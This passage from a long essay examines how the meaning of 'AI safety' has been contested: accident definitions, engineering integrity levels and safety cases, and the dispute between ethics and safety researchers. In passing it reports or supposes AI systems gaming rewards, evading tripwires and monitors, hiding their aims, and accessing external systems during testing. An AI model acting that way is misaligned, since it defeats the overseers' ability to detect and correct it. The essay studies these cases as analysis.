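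Hendrycks and colleagues graded twelve research problems by importance. The lowest grade was for problems where progress would reduce the risk of catastrophes, and the highest was for those where it would reduce the risk of the more plausible permanent ones. Besides poor design, they considered attackers, insecure software around a system, and leaders who make bad decisions in a crisis. They worried that future models might readily give bomb-making instructions, so the weapon recipe, which Amodei and colleagues had set aside as abuse, now fell within safety. Fairness was again left out, this time for reasons of scope, though they supported research on it. Their definition covers more causes of harm than the 2016 one and gives more weight to the largest harms.

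### The bridge argument

Research on today's accidents may also help prevent a catastrophe if present and future systems fail for the same reasons. Amodei and colleagues came close to making this argument when they predicted that their empirical work would be "robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks. The argument depends on four claims, some better supported than others.

The argument in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" begins with the claim that accidents have general causes, which seems the best supported of its four claims. Amodei and colleagues rejected the objection that each bad reward is a single designer's mistake, which a more competent designer would have avoided. Their reasons were that reward hacking had turned up in circuits, video games and advertising, and that its causes recur. For example, a cleaning robot never sees the whole office, so any reward based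 on what it sees is an imperfect measure of cleanliness.

The same causes must then persist or worsen as systems become more capable. Amodei and colleagues reasoned that a more complicated system offers more ways to exploit its reward, just as a longer program contains more bugs. They also expected systems acting without supervision to do harm that people could not correct in time. This was mostly a forecast in 2016. By 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that larger language models repeated more misconceptions, though they still had limited evidence of this kind.

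Concern about catastrophic accidents depends on the idea that a failure that is harmless in a weak system could cause a catastrophe in a strong one. A program that tampers with a board game's score counter only spoils the game, but a far more capable system trying to protect its reward might act against the people who could change it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, report that arguments for the danger of advanced AI typically predict that more capable systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision, and that these goals will conflict with human flourishing. Writers illustrate this prediction with examples of badly specified rewards in existing systems. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* describes Garfinkel as in favour of expanding AI safety work, but doubtful that the classic arguments, which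 often rest on accidents, have been examined closely enough given how much money and how many careers they have redirected.

Finally, what researchers learn from present systems must help with more capable ones. The examples of failure give little evidence that it will. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a boat-racing program that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. This shows that a reward can encourage the wrong behavior, but a fix for that program might not work on a system that understood it was being corrected.

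Several of the same researchers gave reasons for doubt. Steinhardt pointed out that an AI's abilities might change too quickly for the usual trial and error. He also thought an AI could learn facts more easily than values, because it can notice false beliefs when its predictions fail but may never get evidence that its values are wrong. Amodei and colleagues suggested planting a tempting flaw in a system's reward as a tripwire, to alert operators if the system exploited it. They admitted that a capable enough system might recognise the tripwire, avoid it, and do something less obvious instead.

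Hendrycks and colleagues described hazards that do not exist in smaller versions of a system. GPT-3, an early large language model, could do arithmetic that smaller versions could not, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. They feared that covert behaviour could appear in the same way, citing simple digital organisms that evolved to play dead when they detected a monitor and to behave differently once it was gone. They also wrote that safety methods for electromechanical hardware had not carried over to software, and that software methods should not be expected to carry over to machine learning. The same reasoning would apply to whatever comes after present machine learning.

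Their case for starting early therefore relies less on particular techniques transferring. They cite a report for the US Defense Department which found that about 75% of the most critical safety decisions come early in a system's development. They add that solutions need time as well as expert review, noting that a flawed proof of the four-colour theorem went unchallenged for years. They expect some of the problems and strategies on their list to change, and think success will depend on a large and capable research community.

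This version of the bridge argument is easier to defend, because experienced people can adapt when their methods fail. But it would justify almost any careful work on machine learning, and it gives little guidance about which accidents to study. Someone could also accept the accident definition and still reject the bridge argument. A car and a superhuman machine may fail for the same reason, but a fix that engineers can test on a thousand cars may be impossible to test on the machine.

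## Safety in engineering, and the engineers' objection

Engineers who certify lifts, reactors and aircraft define safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. A lift with a frayed cable is therefore unsafe even if nobody has fallen, and a type of airliner can count as safe although a few have crashed. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about a Chinese word that can mean either safety or security, engineers first ask whether the system will harm its surroundings, with or without an attacker.

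### Hazards and acceptable risk

Safety engineers start by listing hazards. Under ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a hot surface or a heavy load. A hazardous situation arises when a person comes close enough to be hurt, and harm is the injury itself, such as a burn or a broken foot, as *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) sets out. Engineers estimate the risk from each hazard by combining how likely it is to hurt someone with how badly. They remove the hazard if they can, guard against it if they can't, and then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

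Calculation can't settle how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, was one of the first to quantify it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts that he proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of one death a year for every 10,000 people, about the risk people already accept in ordinary life. He also noticed that societies add up harm in different ways. On what he called an individual scale, one person disabled for a year is worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, though the number of lost days is the same. Starr thought that engineers in a democracy should measure the risk and leave the choice of limit to public institutions.

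Safety in this sense is a property of a system in a particular context of use. A program that reads road signs may be safe in a car park and unsafe on a foggy motorway. In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2024) includes in this context the surrounding software, hardware and roads, the people who rely on the system, and politics, as when a hospital uses AI because it is short of staff. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and have no test for whether vehicles in general are safe.

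Traditionally, safety engineering has been concerned with death, injury, severe psychological damage, the loss of equipment or infrastructure and, increasingly, pollution. The self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is therefore the standard example. The teenager's suicide should also count because it is a death, even though the chatbot causes it through words. The loan model, the swearing chatbot and the misplaced advertisement do not count. The weapon recipe is a borderline case. Habli treats malicious harm as a security matter, but ISO 21448, a safety standard for systems that cause danger without breaking down, includes foreseeable misuse as a source of risk.

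### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is a standard for automatic protection systems, such as the electronics that shut down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first edition between 1998 and 2000, and carmakers, railways and the nuclear industry have since produced their own versions.

Suppose the pressure in a reactor vessel would rise to a dangerous level once every ten years, and the regulator will tolerate one explosion in 20,000 years. The shutdown system would face 2,000 emergencies in that time and could fail in only one of them, so it would need to meet safety integrity level 3 on a scale of four. If the vessel also had a mechanical relief valve that worked nine times out of ten, the shutdown system would face only 200 emergencies and would need only level 2, provided the two did not tend to fail together. The ILO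 Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational health and safety, describes combining several layers of protection in this way to achieve the required reduction in risk.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour of continuous operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
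| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

The middle column applies to systems that have to act no more than once a year, and the right-hand column to those that act more often or all the time. The level alone doesn't determine whether a plant is safe. The level that a particular application needs depends on the hazard. IEC 61508 does not specify it, as the equipment maker Omron explains in *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change*.

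### Level 4 and the 50% bar

A level 4 protection system may fail at most once in 10,000 emergencies. Yudkowsky's bar for a safe AGI, a chance of at most 50% that it kills over a billion people, seems to allow a failure probability 5,000 times as high, or 50,000 times as high as the strict end of level 4. By the hourly limit, a system at the lenient end of level 4 would have to run for about 7,900 years to reach a 50% chance of one dangerous failure.

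These ratios compare unlike things. The level 4 figures are rates, per emergency or per hour, while Yudkowsky's figure is a total for everything that follows a single release. Level 4 also describes a protective device, whose failure hurts someone only if there is an emergency at the time and the other layers of protection also fail. If the reactor's shutdown system failed in one emergency out of 10,000, there would be an explosion about once in 100,000 years. Yudkowsky's figure is the chance of the deaths themselves, counting only outcomes with more than a billion. The evidence also differs, because engineers can count how often valves and relays break, while a 50% chance of mass death from a machine nobody has built is one person's estimate.

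Starr's limit allows a fairer comparison because it concerns each person's chance of dying. A machine with a 40% chance of killing everybody would pass Yudkowsky's bar, but it would expose each person to as much risk as Starr's upper limit would permit over 4,000 years (0.4 ÷ 0.0001). This comparison leaves out the additional loss when everyone dies at once.

By engineering standards, Yudkowsky's "safe" machine is very unsafe. But he was comparing it with the extinction he expects otherwise, while Starr was asking how much risk a society should accept from a power source it could do without.

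### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. The idea came from the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago, and regulators in several industries use safety cases to decide whether to approve a system.

The makers of a warehouse robot might claim that it will not crush a worker in a particular warehouse. They might argue that it stops whenever a person comes within two metres, and offer tests of its sensors in dust and darkness as evidence. A critic might object that shelves could hide a crouching worker from the sensors. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater, and the makers must answer it or change the robot. The argument would not show that the same robot is safe in a hospital.

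### Fearnley and Habli's account of creep

Showing that a concept has crept requires a starting definition. Fearnley and Habli, both at the University of York, took theirs from safety science, the discipline behind these standards. They chose it because many writers already treat AI safety research as an extension of that discipline, its definition is built into standards with legal and industrial weight, and its practitioners broadly agree on what safety means. They acknowledged that this definition is dominant in the field but not the only one.

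They found horizontal creep in two directions, towards systemic injustice and towards existential risk. Safety engineers had treated injustice as a secondary matter, if at all. On this account, the catastrophic meaning of "safety" is also an expansion of the term.

Fearnley and Habli call existential risk a new concern because it covers more than extinction, including the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value. That is persuasive for a future in which people survive under the control of machines. It is much less so for one in which they all die, because killing everyone would harm human health, which is at the centre of the engineers' definition of safety. In the extinction case, the hazard, a machine that might work against its operators, is less familiar than the harm.

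The vertical creep that Fearnley and Habli describe concerns psychological harm. Engineers had long counted trauma as a harm, and they redesigned cockpits that overloaded pilots with information. Chatbot researchers now also count anxiety, loneliness and emotional dependence. Fearnley and Habli trace part of this change to concern for vulnerable people, since a conversation that leaves most users unharmed may damage a few.

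Their evidence consists of examples from papers, laws and official documents, which show that the wide usage exists but not how common it is or when it spread. They also acknowledge that they are partly comparing two fields, safety in general and AI safety, instead of following one group's usage through time, which weakens the finding as a historical claim. The Singularity Institute's researchers may never have held the engineers' concept. If so, they used the same word for a different concept rather than stretching the engineers' one.

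Fearnley and Habli list benefits and drawbacks of a wider concept of safety without deciding which are greater. A wider concept encourages assessors to consider all of a system's effects, how those effects interact, and what trade-offs they require. It may also improve safety cases, because developers who can no longer assume that "harm" means physical injury have to state which harms they have reduced and for whom.

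The problems Fearnley and Habli describe include overload and conflict. John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained after the 2023 summit that officials had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". Attention to existential risk also brought an association with longtermism, a movement that gives great weight to the distant future, which other researchers on safe and responsible AI resent. Fearnley and Habli warn that a concept wide enough to cover everything could become useless in practice, but also that the traditional one may miss real harms. Their hope for clearer safety cases depends on somebody demanding them, because a broad term otherwise makes it easier to leave the harm unspecified.

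### The engineers' objection

Unlike Fearnley and Habli, some other people with a background in safety engineering say the change was a mistake. They argue that the word had a settled technical sense, that AI researchers departed from it, and that the departure does harm.

There is good evidence that engineering has a settled method for judging safety. Engineers in many industries assess hazards, combine likelihood with severity, and compare the result with a limit. They agree less about which harms count. The *IEC61508 Guide* refers to physical injury and damage to health. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, includes monetary assets, which, read literally, might cover the embarrassed advertiser. Habli defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" and wants it to cover discrimination, misinformation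 and threats to democracy as well as injury. He would therefore include the loan model, which the baseline in his paper with Fearnley leaves out.

Safety engineers are still debating the boundary of their field. Habli and McDermid (2024) asked in a newsletter for safety engineers whether their community could realistically take on moral, social and economic harms. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) describes growing pressure from governments and researchers to do so. Engineers therefore give only partial support to the claim that safety has always meant physical safety.

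On the second premise, Khlaaf identifies two departures. One is defining safety as the prevention of accidents, a definition that Amodei and colleagues popularised. Engineers prefer to start from hazards because they can find them before anyone gets hurt, and because the link between a particular failure and an eventual accident is often unclear. Some component failures are harmless, and people can die even when every component works.

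The other is treating alignment as safety. Engineers use the word "requirement" for what people want a system to do, and they work out separately what harm it could do while meeting that requirement. A self-driving car might have a requirement to bring its passenger to an address, and a safety requirement to avoid collisions on the way. Khlaaf argues that alignment is a kind of requirement, so a developer who equates it with safety can skip the analysis of harm. In her view, better values don't remove the need for that analysis, because a system with good intentions can still cause harm that nobody has explored. Some who fear extinction would partly agree, since they too separate alignment from safety.

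Raji and Dobbe's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) tests the accident definition on real events. The 2016 paper sorted problems by where in the technical design process something went wrong. Raji and Dobbe matched three of its problems to real cases and looked for what each description left out. If a hospital tool misses tumours, for example, someone using the 2016 scheme would look for poor training data or a badly chosen goal. A system-safety engineer would also ask why no doctor caught the mistake, and might find that the hospital had bought the tool to make up for a lack of doctors, a hazard that better data would not remove. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, made the same criticism of the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments.

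The third premise, that the departure does harm, is the hardest to establish. Khlaaf worries about false assurance, in which buyers hear a familiar word and assume that a developer has met the standards behind it. In their later paper, Khlaaf and Myers West call the process "safety revisionism" and apply it to military AI. They fear that officials will approve systems with only a veneer of safety, and that AI companies will decide how many deaths are tolerable, a decision Starr wanted to keep away from technologists. Their example is Task Force Lima, a US Defense Department group that assessed AI models by their general capabilities when, in their view, it should have used established military procedures.

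Khlaaf and Myers West do not identify an accident caused by someone misunderstanding the word "safety", and the Defense Department might have wanted to move quickly whatever researchers called their work. They also argue that talk of existential risk helps to justify rapid adoption by feeding the idea of a race that the United States must win. That may be true of some companies and officials, but it fits Yampolskiy badly, since he wanted review boards with the power to ban research on general intelligence. Their argument is plausible as a warning about false assurance, a known danger wherever technical terms carry legal weight, but less convincing as an explanation of why governments want AI.

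### Replies to the engineers

Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much technical work on AI safety can be seen as safety engineering, but they object to defining AI safety that way because the definition would exclude projects that aim to prevent harm from AI by other means. It would probably exclude the diplomacy that Soares compared to keeping a space race from ending in nuclear war. An engineer could answer that such projects are valuable but need another name, but would then give up the claim that the narrower definition describes what people in the field do.

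Others reply that the established methods rely on engineers already knowing how a system can fail. Hendrycks and colleagues doubted for this reason that older safety methods would carry over to machine learning, and Khlaaf agrees in part. Failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each part can break and trace the consequences, was developed for hardware. Hardware parts wear out at random, and engineers can measure how often. Software doesn't wear out, but if two parts of a program change the same number at the wrong moment, it will fail whenever those conditions recur, until someone redesigns it. Khlaaf concludes that measuring random failures cannot reveal design faults, and that the problem is worse for machine learning, where behaviour is harder to predict.

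This is in some tension with her later paper, in which she and Myers West criticise AI companies for replacing methods such as failure modes and effects analysis with looser ones. The two positions are compatible if engineers apply the older methods to the whole system, including the sensors, the operators and the weapon, and use other methods for the model inside it. But the model, which is the hardest part, would still lack an established method.

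Khlaaf proposes defining the conditions in which a system should work, called its operational design domain, an idea she borrows from self-driving cars. For a car, the domain might specify roads, weather and speeds. Engineers can then ask which hazards arise inside the domain and how the car might stray outside it. A general-purpose chatbot has no such limits. People use it to write poems, diagnose rashes and repair boilers, and Khlaaf says the number of applications makes its overall risk impossible to assess. Habli adds that developers often deliberately avoid naming a purpose, and that outsiders trying to assess a particular use seldom have access to the model or its training data.

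Engineers argue that nobody should call a system safe without being able to say what it is for. Critics worried about catastrophe object that general-purpose models are already in use, and that refusing to call them safe does nothing to prevent a disaster. Both can be right, because the engineering definition gives good reason to withhold approval from a general-purpose model but little guidance on making one less dangerous.

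### Safety cases in AI companies

AI companies have meanwhile borrowed from safety engineering. According to Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework referred to "safety cases with red-team validation" and called for developers to set a target for a model's robustness on the basis of a safety case. Red-teaming means attacking a model to provoke harmful behaviour. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this use of safety cases reverses the order. Engineers set a bridge's load limit first, then use the safety case to argue that the bridge meets it. They cannot derive the limit from the safety case, because the bridge would then always pass.

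Companies also proposed "affirmative cases" that a model would not try to undermine safety measures on its own or cause a large-scale catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that the companies give no probability and do not define "catastrophe", so no evidence could show that a model had met these claims. The criticism is fair, though a company could answer it by supplying both. The probability would be difficult to estimate, because nobody has a record of such failures.

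Borrowing the safety case from engineering has supporters among safety engineers and among those who fear extinction. Krueger, who promoted the term "existential safety", co-wrote a 2024 paper on using safety cases to justify the safety of advanced AI, and Fearnley and Habli cite it as an example of how the method could grow. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) call the debate about safety cases for the most advanced systems "nascent" and reconsider their foundations. They keep the traditional requirement that the argument concern deployment in a given context, which is hard to meet for a general-purpose model.

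A company can follow a recognised standard without producing a safety case. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses catastrophic risks under the California act and systemic risks under European law, draws on several risk-management standards, including ISO 42001. Khlaaf had classed the draft of that standard as organisational risk management, a continuous process by which a company tracks its risks, and distinguished this from the assessment of a particular system.

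An incident at OpenAI in 2026 was closer to the kind of problem safety cases were made for. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened test-environment isolation, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The system, the setting and the event to prevent were all specific enough for a structured argument. A safety case written only for public deployment would have come too late, because the incident happened before release.

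The integrity levels would be harder to apply to a model that can search for a gap in a network barrier. A valve that sticks once in 10,000 emergencies does so no matter who would benefit, but the model may try thousands of routes and use the one that works. The barrier's failure rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of whether it would hold against the model.

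## Bias, rights and democracy as safety questions

The engineers' baseline leaves out the loan model because the model injures nobody. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson argued in *Science* in 2023 that "AI safety" should cover harms of this kind. The title of their editorial, *AI safety on whose terms?*, also raised the question of who gets to define the term.

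### Lazar and Nelson's premises

Lazar and Nelson started from evidence about older technologies. According to them, years of research had shown that when nobody checks advanced digital technologies, people use them to "pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice, and democracy". Their claim covers only unchecked technologies, so a lender that regulators inspect closely is not a counterexample.

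They then assumed that advanced AI would be like those technologies. This is reasonable, since the companies that sell language models want money and influence as much as earlier software companies did. People could use AI to seize power and also lose control of it, so the assumption would still stand if Yudkowsky objected that earlier software, unlike the AI he fears, had no goals of its own.

Lazar and Nelson concluded that making advanced AI safe means reducing the risks to rights, justice and democracy "too". The evidence alone doesn't establish this. They also need a last premise about the word "safe", that a technology is safe only if it doesn't threaten what people value most. A tycoon who buys every newspaper in a country may endanger its democracy, but few people would call the newspapers unsafe. An engineer can reject the premise about safety and still agree with everything Lazar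 and Nelson say about power and profit.

Their proposal about method is easier to accept. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* describes it as a call for "sociotechnical" safety work, which studies a system's risks together with the people and institutions around it. For the loan model, that would mean asking who chose its target, whether a refused applicant can appeal, and what the bank gains from refusing. Raji and Dobbe recommended something similar for accidents, so a researcher can adopt the method and still count only a short list of harms as safety problems.

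### The Ada Lovelace Institute's four types of harm

In September 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body concerned with data and AI, asked the UK government for a broad definition of AI safety. Its *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) called for "an expansive one". *Seizing the 'AI moment'* (Davies and Birtwistle, 2023), an article for the institute, sorted the harms the definition should cover into four types.

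| Type | Where the harm comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental | A system fails or acts in an unexpected way | Self-driving car crashes; discrimination in sifting job applications |
| Misuse | Somebody uses a system maliciously | Misinformation made with a chatbot or image generator |
| Supply chain | The process of making the system | Poor labour practices; environmental damage; improper use of personal data |
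| Structural | AI changes social, political or economic systems | Concentrated markets; the combined effect of misinformation on democratic institutions |

Davies and Birtwistle put car crashes and biased job filters in the same category, although the engineers' baseline would separate them. Their scheme has no minimum severity, so a swearing chatbot would count as a small accident and an escaped AI system as an enormous one. They included extinction, but grouped it with mass unemployment among the harms that are difficult or impossible to prove.

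They supported the broad definition by comparing AI with medicines, air travel and food, where they said safety rules maintain public trust and protect values people care about. One of their examples was whether food will stay affordable. That is a poor example, because affordable food can still be contaminated with salmonella, and food safety inspectors don't assess its price.

They argued more convincingly from evidence that a definition built around extreme risks would in practice exclude every existing AI system from international governance, though existing systems are the ones known to cause harm. They added that a system's danger depends heavily on where people use it, so an old and simple program may do unexpected damage in a new setting. This is close to the engineers' view that safety is a property of a system in its context. But the argument doesn't show that the rules for existing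 systems must be *safety* rules, because laws on discrimination and data protection apply to banks whether or not anyone calls them safety laws.

### Was "AI safety" always broad?

Nelson's claim that safety work had always been broad until the UK narrowed it in 2023 is partly historical. To support it, she pointed Albergotti to a speech US Vice President Kamala Harris gave at the time of the summit, which covered young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers. But a speech from November 2023 can't show what the term meant before then.

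The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is better evidence. Tech Policy Press reads its first principle, "Safe and Effective Systems", as drawing on conventional safety science and covering discrimination and bias. But Nelson led the work on the Blueprint, so it reflects her own usage more than anyone else's. The Blueprint also has a separate principle on algorithmic discrimination, which the White House probably would not have included if it thought "safe" already covered the subject.

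Other early documents are evidence against her view. Amodei and colleagues in 2016 and Hendrycks and colleagues in 2021 supported research on fairness but did not include it in their accounts of safety. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) dates the two main conferences for research on bias and accountability to 2018. One has "Ethics" in its name and the other has "Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency", but neither name includes "Safety".

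The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI. In a talk that November, he said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, and that he had since learned the two communities despised each other. Häggström (2024) retells the story in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and thinks Aaronson exaggerated, though less than one might wish. An outsider in 2022 could therefore understand "AI safety" as broadly as Nelson does, while people in the two fields distinguished it from "AI ethics".

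Nelson's description of the UK is partly right. The organisers of the AI Fringe, a series of events that accompanied the summit, wanted to broaden the discussion beyond "Frontier AI safety", meaning the safety of the most advanced models. Yet the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* listed societal harms alongside misuse and autonomous systems. Fearnley and Habli also quote the new institute's list of safety-relevant properties, which includes biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The UK seems to have narrowed the range of systems more than the range of harms. An advanced chatbot that gave racist advice would interest the institute, while a bank's ordinary loan model probably would not.

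Nelson is right that researchers had long studied a wide range of harms from algorithms, but the documents suggest that they mostly didn't call this work "AI safety".

### Why many ethics researchers refused the word

In her 2023 essay *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical*, Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the idea that AI ethics and AI safety had split apart. The word "schism" implies that the two fields were once united, which she disputed in the title.

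*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) gives Bender's history some support. It traces the ethics community to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and the alignment community to mid-twentieth-century problems in control theory, the study of how to steer machines. Many members of the two groups had had little contact with each other. Bender and Nelson were both defending research on present harms, but their histories are hard to combine. If the groups were always separate and one of them called its work AI safety, the term did not always cover the other's work.

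Fearnley and Habli cite Bender's essay as an example of researchers questioning what the AI safety community contributes. Bristow and colleagues collect these critics' reasons. Some reject the community's philosophical roots, which they connect with eugenics and longtermism. Others say the community is a small group of well-educated, affluent white men who claim to speak for humanity, or that companies punished employees for raising concerns about algorithmic harms and then spent heavily on extinction risk. People who hold these views have little reason to call their own work "AI safety".

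These complaints are best judged separately. How companies treat their critics is relevant to deciding whom to trust, but a theory's origins do not show whether a machine could escape control. Researchers on the other side reply that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the supporters of that work believe.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also argues that "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near-future. On that view, a lending program and a chatbot share no kind of safety that could be studied, and "AI safety" is a bad name in both its wide and narrow senses.

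Bristow and colleagues list a reason to claim the word instead: reserving "safety" for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people the police stop. The broad definition still left some critics uneasy. In November 2023, Harris told her audience to consider "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, observed that many people applauded Harris's mention of current harms, but that she had still centered policy on "safe AI".

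The word "ethics" fits no better. Bristow and colleagues point out that concern for people in the distant future is itself a position in moral philosophy, so someone trying to prevent extinction is doing something ethical in any ordinary sense of the word. Ethics is therefore the wider concept, since it covers what people ought to do, and providing safety is one of those things. When the terms are used as names for research communities, however, neither includes the other, and each refers to a particular set of people, conferences and worries.

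### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

Many ethics researchers also feared that the narrow meaning would draw attention away from people whom AI was already hurting. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, before ChatGPT's release, reports that interviewed experts thought stories about superintelligence were important but might distract from pressing current issues. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In a passage quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, they wrote, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

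Häggström argues that attention to extinction would reduce attention to other harms only if total attention were fixed, and that it might instead raise interest in AI in general. He describes two early attempts to test this. Grunewald examined measures of attention and resources after two widely reported open letters on AI risk in spring 2023, and found a substantial rise for AI ethics over the rest of the year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for dealing with ethical problems. Häggström calls neither conclusive, and many other events in 2023 could have raised interest in AI ethics.

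Hoes and Gilardi (2025) later ran a much larger test, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, with three online experiments and 10,800 participants in total. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate social effects, or emphasised its benefits. They worried much more about immediate risks than existential ones, and the apocalyptic headlines did not reduce their worry about immediate risks. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

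The experiments are good evidence about what the public worries about after reading headlines. But critics worry at least as much about regulators, universities and funders, which have fixed budgets and a limited number of meetings. Grunewald's measures address that concern more directly, but they cover less than a year. So the distraction claim looks wrong about the public but remains open for institutions.

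Häggström expected each side to accuse the other of stealing attention, but found that most of the calls to be quiet came from the ethics side. He acknowledges that he works mainly on the safety side. But Yudkowsky, who is also on the safety side, told Albergotti he suspected that bias researchers were broadening the word "in an effort to kill anti-extinction efforts". Häggström mentions critics who suspect that people raise extinction to distract from real problems. Neither accusation comes with much evidence about motives.

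The dispute also depends on whether existential risk from AI is real. Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of AI companies, called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Häggström accepts that if she is right, money should go elsewhere. If she is wrong, the survey results matter less, because some distraction might be justified.

### Common causes

Bristow and colleagues think both groups want to address the same root causes, including competitive pressure and weak accountability. A lender afraid of a faster rival may start using a credit model before anyone has compared its refusals by race. An AI company afraid of a rival's next release may cut short its tests of a system that could escape control. A law that required testing before release and let outsiders inspect the results would help in both cases. Davies and Birtwistle make a similar point and conclude that a broad definition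 need not detract from work on extreme risks.

This reply is persuasive about laws and institutions but weaker on technical work. An inspector can find the loan model's fault by comparing its decisions across groups, whereas a system that hid its aims until nobody could stop it would leave no such evidence.

Häggström's comparison of AI safety and AI ethics partly supports the reply. He says the fields differ mostly in emphasis. Safety researchers concentrate on what happens when AI becomes able to compete with humanity for control, while ethics researchers concentrate on harms from present technology, such as bias, deepfakes, loss of privacy and energy use. He wants to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because many experts now expect the decisive period within years. Bristow and colleagues also dislike "near-term", but because bias and inequality will persist.

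Two disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the common causes. People in the alignment community generally think uncontrollable agents will eventually be possible, while people in the ethics community generally consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The two communities also tend to value different things. Bristow and colleagues describe alignment research as mainly utilitarian, aiming to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and ethics research as giving priority to those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Because of this difference, the two communities would spend the same grant differently even if they agreed on every probability.

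Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether biased algorithms and a future loss of control could be points on one scale of unequal power and lost human agency. The idea has some appeal because a person refused a loan by a biased algorithm and a person living under machine rule would both have lost a say in what happens to them. One difference is that the loan applicant has lost it to a bank, whose managers a court can summon.

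### The loan model that works as designed

Suppose a bank orders a model that approves anyone whose predicted chance of default is below 5%. It approves 700 of 1,000 white applicants and 450 of 1,000 Black applicants. Its predictions are equally accurate for both groups. The gap exists because past discrimination left Black families with smaller savings and shorter credit records, which predict default. An engineer checking the model against its specification would find nothing wrong.

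One answer is that the model is unjust but not unsafe, so the bank and the courts would have to deal with it under discrimination law and a safety agency would have no role. Albergotti defends this kind of division by pointing out that the US workplace safety agency does not also police discrimination at work. Fearnley and Habli see some value in it too, because even an imperfect distinction between safety and ethics helps to settle who must prevent a harm and who must answer for it afterwards. The drawback is that enforcement may come late if it depends on complaints, because each refused applicant sees only one refusal and never learns of the 700 and the 450.

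Another answer is that the model is unsafe, as it would be under Habli's wide definition, which includes discrimination as a harm. The developer and the bank would then have to check for the disparity before launch, as a carmaker checks for faulty brakes. But his definition, like other engineers' definitions, rules out only unacceptable risk, so a small enough risk still counts as safe. That is reasonable for brakes, but a bank that deliberately refused one qualified customer in 10,000 because of her race could not defend itself by saying that the rate was low.

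The injustice also does not depend on the size of the harm. If the refused customer got a cheaper loan from another bank, a safety engineer would have little harm to record, but the first bank would still have wronged her.

The most defensible answer is therefore that the model is both, if "unsafe" is used in Habli's wide sense. Safety methods are good at finding the disparity before it harms anyone. Discrimination law should decide how much disparity is too much, because rights should not be governed by a tolerable rate of injury. The developer would have to measure and disclose the disparity. The bank would have to answer for using the model, since it chose the 5% rule and would bear the cost of changing it. Correcting the difference in savings is a job for governments, because neither the developer nor the bank can do it.

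A bank that saw the figures and kept the model would be hard to classify under Davies and Birtwistle's scheme. The harm would no longer be an accident, and the bank might not be malicious, so the harm would have to count as structural. Lazar and Nelson's method works better here because it starts with the bank's interests and the applicant's lack of power, and does not depend on finding a fault in the software.

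### Whether the two fields are moving closer

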